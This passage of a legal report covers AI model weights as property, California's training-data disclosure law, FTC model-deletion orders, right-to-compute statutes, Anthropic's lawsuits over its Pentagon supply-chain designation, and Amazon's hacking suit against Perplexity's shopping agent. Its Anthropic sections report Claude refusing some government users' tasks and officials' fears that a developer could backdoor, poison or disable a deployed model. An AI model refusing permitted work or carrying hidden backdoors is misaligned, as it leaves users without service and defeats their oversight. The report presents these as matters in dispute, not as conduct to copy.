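*Horne* covers only seizure. Courts usually judge limits on use by the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test, so governments try to keep their programmes from counting as seizures. In 2026 the federal government defended its Medicare drug price negotiations against two manufacturers by arguing that the programme does not "compel the surrender" of any property, as IPWatchdog's *U.S. Government Says SCOTUS Should Skip Pharma Companies’ Challenge to Medicare Negotiation* (2026) reports.

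An order to destroy property falls somewhere between seizing it and restricting its use. In 2018 Maryland banned bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, and existing owners had to get rid of theirs. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that this was not a taking like the one in *Horne*, because owners did not have to hand the devices to the government or anyone else. On that reasoning, a state that demanded a copy of a model's weights might owe more compensation than one that ordered the developer to delete them.

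Government also has a long-standing power to stop harmful uses of property without compensating the owner. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the manufacture of alcohol even though the ban made a brewery nearly worthless. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia cut down ornamental cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards. The cedar owners had done nothing wrong, but the Court held that the state could choose to save the more valuable crop.

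The Court narrowed this power in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). A regulation that removes all the economic value of land now requires compensation unless existing law, such as the law of nuisance, already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. A legislature therefore can't avoid paying a landowner just by declaring a use harmful. But the Court remarked that an owner of personal property should know that new regulation might make it worthless, and model weights stored on a company's servers look more like personal property than land.

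### California's training data law

The first substantial test of these rules for AI concerns California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their systems. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The governor signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022 but exempts some used for security, aviation and national defence.

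The law requires less than the litigation might suggest. Loring (2026) points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that developers don't have to disclose weights, system architecture or the full contents of their datasets. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general statute on unfair competition.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. A day later it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, and it asked the court to stop the state from demanding more. California replied that xAI had no standing because nobody had tried to enforce the law against it. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, since xAI clearly didn't want to disclose anything further and the state would not promise to leave it alone. PPC Land (2026) describes this as the one thing xAI won. On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused a preliminary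 injunction on all three of the company's constitutional claims.

### Secrets too vague to protect

xAI's first claim was that California was taking its trade secrets. It argued that models differ largely because of the data behind them. A developer building a legal model might use court websites, as everyone does, but another might find better material in a less obvious place. If the second developer has to name its source, rivals can go and get the same data.

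xAI offered two theories of why this was a taking. One relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property when it let union organisers onto their land, because it took away the right to keep people out. xAI reasoned that a trade secret consists of little except the right to keep people out. A law that forces disclosure would then always require payment, like the seizure of the raisins.

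xAI's other theory applied the *Penn Central* factors. The company said that it had started investing in its datasets in early 2023, before anyone introduced the bill, and expected the law to go on protecting its secrets. Disclosure would destroy their value, and the benefit would go to competitors, because ordinary consumers can't judge a model from a list of its datasets.

Bernal did not have to choose between the theories because xAI had not shown that it had any trade secrets for California to take. He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But higher courts require a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from what the industry already knows. In its complaint, xAI discussed AI companies in general and conceded that many of them use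 overlapping data. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

A company that sues to protect a secret has an obvious reason to describe it vaguely in public filings. But courts routinely let companies file confidential details under seal, so xAI could supply the missing details that way if it has them.

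xAI's competitors have made those facts harder to establish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted before the ruling that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general disclosures. If California accepts summaries like theirs, xAI would have to explain why the same level of detail would ruin only xAI. Sokhansanj thought the law's retroactive reach could help the company, because under *Monsanto* the rules in force when a company develops its information affect what it can expect. That argument is strongest for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which xAI released before the governor signed the bill. By the time it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, xAI knew what California would require.

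### A disclosure treated as commercial speech

xAI came closer to winning on compelled speech. Bernal began from the rule in his circuit that a law making a company tell the public something faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A dataset summary isn't an advertisement and doesn't offer to sell anything. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had recently treated speech as commercial if it gives people information about a transaction they might make. Bernal thought the summaries did this by helping people choose between models. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data.

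xAI argued that California was really trying to influence Grok's opinions by exposing data that the state considered biased. The company quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal found that the words came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or any legislator, and that nothing in the law regulated a model's answers.

He therefore applied the intermediate scrutiny of *Central Hudson*. Extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that Bernal considered the more lenient *Zauderer* test but rejected it because the Supreme Court has mostly confined it to misleading advertising. Some accounts, including Loring's, mistakenly say he used *Zauderer*. The stricter test helped xAI a little. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to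 suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but evidence might still show that the law demanded more than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires.

The vagueness claim rests on due process, under which a law must give fair notice of what it requires. xAI complained that the statute doesn't define "dataset" and that a "high-level summary" could mean 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal replied that the list of twelve topics explained what a summary should contain, and that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He left some questions for later, such as whether the law covers all the data used to develop a system or only the data used to train it.

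### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused the case in the meantime, and developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could lose it and still win the case.

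At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. This is the best question to put to California, because consumers could find almost any fact about a product useful. The state's supporters say this demand is modest. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, which argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems and that courts should review accurate product disclosures leniently.

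xAI's takings claim faces a recent precedent from the same court, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report how they set prices, and it can publish even their trade secrets if the public interest calls for it. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, challenged the law. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit analysed forced disclosure of a trade secret as a regulatory taking, using the three *Penn Central* factors. That makes it hard for xAI to argue that disclosure is automatically a taking. PhRMA lost largely because it challenged the whole law and so had to show that every disclosure under it would be a taking. xAI has avoided this mistake by challenging how AB 2013 applies to its own data.

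The *Stolfi* court also reasoned that drug companies could not reasonably expect secrecy because they work in a highly regulated industry. PhRMA (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review that point. xAI warns in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the same reasoning could apply to its training data or Coca-Cola's formula. The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case, and in June 2026 they asked for the federal government's views, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

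*Stolfi* could matter more to AI developers than AB 2013 itself. In 2023 hardly anyone would have called AI a highly regulated industry. But if *Stolfi* stands, each new AI law will make the next one easier to defend, because developers will have less reason to expect that the government won't make them disclose their trade secrets. Legislatures can also avoid the dispute by letting developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as California did in SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced models.

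### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has required companies to destroy models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceived Facebook users to get their data, to delete the data and any algorithms developed from it. The company had gone bankrupt and did not contest the order.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, was still in business when it settled with the FTC in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition, kept photos after promising to delete them, and used some users' pictures to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other companies. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them, even in part. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company would "forfeit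 the fruits of its deception" and noted that in earlier cases the FTC had let offenders keep algorithms that drew much of their value from improperly obtained data.

Similar orders followed. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete images and the algorithms derived from them, and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC's main complaint was that Rite Aid had used face recognition carelessly, so the agency was no longer ordering deletion only in cases where a company had obtained data by deception.

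In these cases the FTC treated a model as property that a company can be made to give up, like stolen goods or the profits of a fraud. The FTC paid no compensation, which takings law often allows when an owner loses property because of wrongdoing. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court even held that Michigan owed nothing to a woman for taking the car she owned jointly with her husband, who had used it to commit a crime without her knowledge.

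The FTC's deletion orders are weak precedents because the companies agreed to them or failed to contest them, so no court decided whether the agency could force deletion on an unwilling owner. The models were also fairly cheap to replace. A developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars would have much more reason to contest deletion. It could argue that deletion is disproportionate if the improper data was a tiny share of the total, and that the agency should accept a fine or retraining instead.

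### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators want to give owners more protection than the Constitution does. Since the 1930s, courts have generally upheld economic regulation that has a rational basis. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This is essentially strict scrutiny, a much harder test to meet. The Act defines computational resources to include software, algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware.

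Takings law lets the government take or restrict property for almost any purpose if it compensates the owner. Montana's test instead requires the state to justify a restriction, but the state owes the owner nothing if it does.

The Act also lists some compelling interests, including stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances that data centres create. A separate safety provision requires anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

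The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could argue that preventing a catastrophe is also a compelling interest, and a court would very likely agree. The state might have more trouble showing that its rule is narrowly tailored. For example, a rule that applied to every model above a certain size would restrict many harmless models to catch a few dangerous ones. The phrase "lawful purposes" may give the state another argument, because a legislature that bans a use makes it unlawful. Courts would have to limit that argument, or the Act would protect nothing.

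In 2025 Ohio legislators introduced a bill similar to Montana's Act, and members of New Hampshire's legislature proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution. Montana's Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or write an AI safety law that overrides it. An amendment to a state constitution would bind the legislature, but neither a statute nor an amendment can block a federal order.

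### The owner's freedom to delete

A developer can use all these rights to resist the state, but it doesn't have to. Everalbum, for example, gave up its models to settle a case. The trustees in *Dartmouth College* had a duty to carry out the donors' wishes, but a developer normally owes its model no comparable duty. Owners may generally alter or destroy what they own, and AI companies routinely retrain and retire models without asking anyone's permission.

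The Takings Clause protects the owner's wealth more than the property itself. *Monsanto* shows that a company with a valid claim may get money but no injunction, and the Supreme Court said in 2019 that courts should not block a taking while the owner has a way to obtain compensation. A government willing to pay could therefore lawfully take a model and erase it, and the developer would have the money to train another.

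Some developers have limited what they will do with their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This is company policy, and the models have no right to enforce it. If Anthropic changed its mind, or sold the weights to a buyer that had made no such promise, property law would favor the owner.

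## Developers' due-process claims against government orders

A due-process claim can get a developer a hearing, sometimes before the government acts, while a takings claim can get it money afterward. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states, and corporations have relied on it since the railroad rate cases. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, brought a Fifth Amendment claim against the US military. One federal court ruled for the company in August, and another ruled against it in September.

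### How much process is due

Procedural due process doesn't stop the government from taking something away. It requires notice and a chance to object, and the amount of each depends on the circumstances. Courts usually decide with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Social Security officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his file, and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

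1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would help.
3. The government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought doctors' written reports made mistakes fairly unlikely, and because he could recover the missed payments if he won the later hearing. Six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on while they waited.

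A developer bringing a due-process claim must first show that it lost liberty or property. This is an obstacle for a government supplier, since nobody has a general right to sell to the government.

### The dispute over two uses of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the government's relationship with Anthropic as good until early 2026. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

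Anthropic's terms for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

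The Department thought these decisions belonged to the military. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors did not raise them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

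In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

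The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter the next day. It took effect immediately and gave the company thirty days to appeal. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

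### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes that let the government exclude a supplier. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, a 2025 order against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis. Challenges under the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

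| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders of 27 February and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The exclusion under the 2018 Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Advance notice under the statute | None required | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
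| Emergency ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | For the government, 8 April |
| Ruling on the merits | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation as it was before 27 February but left the Department free to stop using Claude by lawful means. In August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on its due-process, free-speech and main statutory claims. She rejected its separate claim that the President had exceeded his powers.

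### Reputation and eligibility

A damaged reputation alone does not count as a loss of liberty. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the government must also take away a legal right or benefit. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials could post notices naming people as excessive drinkers, which made it illegal to sell them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that this combination of disgrace and legal prohibition required due process.

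Nine days before Lin's summary judgment, the D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine to a company in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The label hurt its reputation and automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts and financial assistance.

Lin found the same two elements in Anthropic's case. The designation treated the company as an "adversary" of the United States, and the President had publicly accused it of putting American lives at risk. Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work on equal terms. It did not need to show that it was entitled to any particular contract.

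The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth that spring showed it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company since late March. Anthropic estimated that, without the injunction, the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Lin found that a corporation had a liberty interest, but did not discuss the Supreme Court's old rule in *Riggs* that reserved liberty for natural persons. The Court had used the liberty-interest doctrine to protect a woman whom officials called a drunkard. *Hesai* made it look routine to extend that doctrine to companies, and it now protects sensor manufacturers and AI developers.

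### What a hearing could have corrected

The second part of the *Mathews* test favoured Anthropic because the government had misunderstood the technology. Michael warned in his assessment that the company might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. He described the model as a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after delivering a model to the Department's systems, it cannot see the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before the Department approves it. Anthropic could have explained this in March if Hegseth had asked, but it learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit.

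By summer the government had stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. This concern is more serious, because a developer knows much more about its model than a customer does, and testing can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Lin replied that the government had offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate, and that any developer's model carried the same risk. Timing mattered most for due process, because the Department controls when it deploys a new model and so could have questioned Anthropic before acting.

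### When the government may act first

A real emergency can excuse the government from holding a hearing before it acts. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit recognised that a warning might let a suspected terrorist group move its money before the government could freeze it. A later opportunity to object can therefore satisfy due process.

Lin held that the government needs a specific reason of this kind and cannot simply cite "national security". Without one, it must tell the organisation what it plans to do, disclose the unclassified evidence and consider at least a written reply. She took this rule mainly from D.C. Circuit decisions, including *National Council of Resistance of Iran* (2001) and *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2010), which concerned groups the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. *Hesai* applied the same rule to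 the list of Chinese military companies. Lin saw no principled reason to treat Anthropic's designation differently.

The government had also filed its entire record on the public docket, so it could hardly argue that secrecy prevented it from giving notice. Its plan to keep using Claude for up to six months makes it harder to believe there was an emergency, although removing software from military systems takes time.

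Lin accepted that officials could often designate a supplier under the defence statute without advance notice, because there might be a real emergency or the target might be a foreign actor with no due-process rights. But Anthropic was an American company that did a lot of business with the federal government, and the government had not shown that a few weeks' delay would cause harm.

A company that wins only on due process may gain little. In *Hesai* and both terrorism cases, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency but left the designation in force in the meantime. An agency can then disclose its evidence, read the reply and reach the same result. Lin set Anthropic's designation aside because it also violated the defence statute, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. The statute also required Hegseth to explain why less intrusive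 measures would not work, and he had not done so.

### What Lin did not decide

Anthropic also argued that the government had taken its property without due process. Lin did not rule on this argument because the company's liberty interest was enough. She also did not decide whether the stigma was severe enough to shut Anthropic out of its trade, which would have been another way to establish a liberty interest.

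The property theory could matter more in a dispute over the model itself. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), which Lin cited on the value of notice, the President had ordered a company with Chinese owners to sell its wind-farm projects in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a property interest in the projects and was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A developer ordered to give up its weights could make a similar claim without showing harm to its reputation or its chances of winning government work.

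On free speech, Lin decided that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but she did not decide Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination. She also accepted that the Department could choose another AI supplier, so the ruling gives Anthropic no right to keep the military as a customer.

### The D.C. Circuit and the developer's influence

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious about intervening from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges still saw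 "novel and difficult questions" in the case, including what counts as urgent enough to shorten the usual procedure.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on how Anthropic shapes Claude before delivering it. The opinion notes that the company disables some dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic wrote for it. Katsas wrote that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

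Lin had seen less danger in two similar incidents. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Department before the February orders that the company did not object. The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic cannot control a copy of Claude after delivering it to the military, but its training has already influenced what that copy will do.

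The majority concluded that this influence fell under the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade group, explains that the majority relied on the ordinary meanings of these words. To "manipulate" could simply mean to control something skilfully, and to "deny" could mean to refuse permission. On this reading, the government did not have to show bad intentions and could look at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

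Katsas rejected the due-process claim because the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to respond. The 2018 Act allows notice and the opportunity to respond to come after the exclusion when an urgent security interest requires immediate action. On free speech, he found that the Department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

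The statutes' different wording can explain why the courts disagreed about who counts as a supply chain risk, but it cannot fully explain their constitutional disagreement. Lin also reviewed the February orders, which offered no process at all, but she held that the formal designation in March violated due process too. The courts disagreed about whether the Department could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterward, and about whether it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism.

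### The government's case and the dissent

The government has a good argument that motive should not matter much. If a model refuses an order during a battle, soldiers face the same danger whether its developer acted from malice or conscience. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyer Sharon Swingle warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the hearing in May. Katsas pointed out that, even without a remote kill switch, the Department would worry about an unpredictable model.

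Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a related criticism of Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the Department must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on.

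These are good reasons for the Department to stop buying Claude, as Anthropic agreed it could. They also partly support restrictions on contractors, whose work may bring Claude into military systems indirectly. They do not justify Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even outside their military work. In the California case, the government conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

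At the hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her dissent, she argued that Congress wrote the 2018 Act to stop "nefarious actors" who secretly subvert a product. She objected that, under the majority's reading, a supplier could be considered a security risk just for being willing to enforce contract restrictions that the Department considered unreasonable. According to CCIA, her dissent dealt only with the statute, so it did not address the majority's position on due process.

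### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also argued that Secretary Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with the circuit's own precedents.

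*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and that the Act's legislative history suggests a narrower purpose. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction, but Henderson's dissent makes a rehearing more plausible.

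When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Until it decides, the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force. Anthropic's victory in California therefore removes the government-wide ban and one of the two designations, but does not restore its business with the Department.

### Anthropic's rights and Claude's position

Every right at issue in the two lawsuits belonged to Anthropic. The company's reputation was damaged, and it lost eligibility for contracts. The protected speech was its criticism of the government, including an essay by Amodei, a newspaper interview and his statement of 26 February. Lin did not have to decide whether Claude's output is speech, so her ruling does not help resolve the question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*.

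Nobody asked for notice or a hearing on Claude's behalf, or argued that removing Claude from government computers would harm it. The stigma-plus doctrine would not have helped such a claim much. Even if a court accepted that Claude had a reputation to lose, Claude had no legal right to compete for contracts, so the government could not have taken that right away. To rely on *Hesai*, an AI system would first need a legal right or benefit of its own.

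The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's view that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas used this to show how much influence Anthropic has over the model, which supported the government's case. A lawyer for an AI system could later quote the same words to suggest that the system has a character of its own, although they are Amodei's description and the court made no such finding.

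## AI systems acting through users and companies

An AI system with no rights of its own can still use someone else's. A customer can let it shop through their account, and a company's owner can let it decide what the company buys and signs. Neither arrangement requires a court to recognize the AI system as a person, because the customer and the company are already legal persons.

### Contracts made by software

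Technology companies call such software an "agent", but in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary of agency law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

Software can make contracts that bind people. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the programs. If a shopper's AI agent orders the wrong toaster, the shopper is therefore probably bound by the purchase, subject to the usual rules on mistakes and returns.

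These rules determine when a program binds its user, but not whether a shop must give the program access. That second question reached a federal appeals court in 2026.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, which is best known for its AI search engine, makes a web browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

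In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and respect Amazon's decisions about AI agents in its store. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon was trying to stop people "from shopping with their own AI assistants", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization, and a company that sues under it must show at least $5,000 in losses.

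Perplexity's supporters made two arguments that are easy to confuse. One was that an agent has its user's permissions, so a customer who may open her own account may presumably do it with any tool she likes. The other was that Perplexity never entered Amazon's computers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company argued that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers" was by Comet's users.

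The argument that users' permission is enough had already failed in the same circuit in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). A start-up had used people's Facebook accounts, with their consent, to send messages through the site, and the Ninth Circuit held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook told the start-up to stay out. Judge Maxine Chesney followed the same approach when she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

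### A tool, not a person

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. In his opinion, Judge Milan Smith first considered who had accessed Amazon's computers. The panel found that Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the user's machine and never directly with Amazon's. It also rejected the idea that Perplexity had gained access by using the assistant as its instrument, concluding that the user had gained access with the assistant's help.

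The assistant could not be the one gaining access either. The CFAA applies to "whoever" enters a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes companies but not software. However advanced, the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges worried that customers might be committing a crime by helping Perplexity if Amazon was right. They also thought Amazon had weak evidence of harm. Amazon complained in part that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

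EFF, whose description of the technology the court praised, welcomed the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute also welcomed it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, which notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged a narrow reading of the hacking laws.

The court decided that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing the website, so it never had to decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* still applies when a company's own servers connect to a website. That makes the decision fairly narrow, since many AI agents run on their developer's computers instead of the user's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that a more autonomous agent, or one that its developer controls more closely, might also lead to a different result.

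Perplexity benefited from the fact that its assistant was not a legal person. If the law had treated it as one, Amazon could have argued that a third party was entering its customers' accounts after Amazon had told it to stay out. Advocates who want AI agents to act widely online might therefore prefer, for now, that courts keep calling them tools.

### Terms of service

The panel stressed that it was interpreting only the two hacking statutes and was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". In a footnote, it said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asked what this means for customers. If it is the user who accesses Amazon's site, Amazon may have claims against the user, and people could break a contract by sending an agent to a site whose terms they had not read.

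Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The case then continued in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity misdescribed how its system works, the ruling could be weakened, because the panel's reasoning depended on which computers communicated with which.

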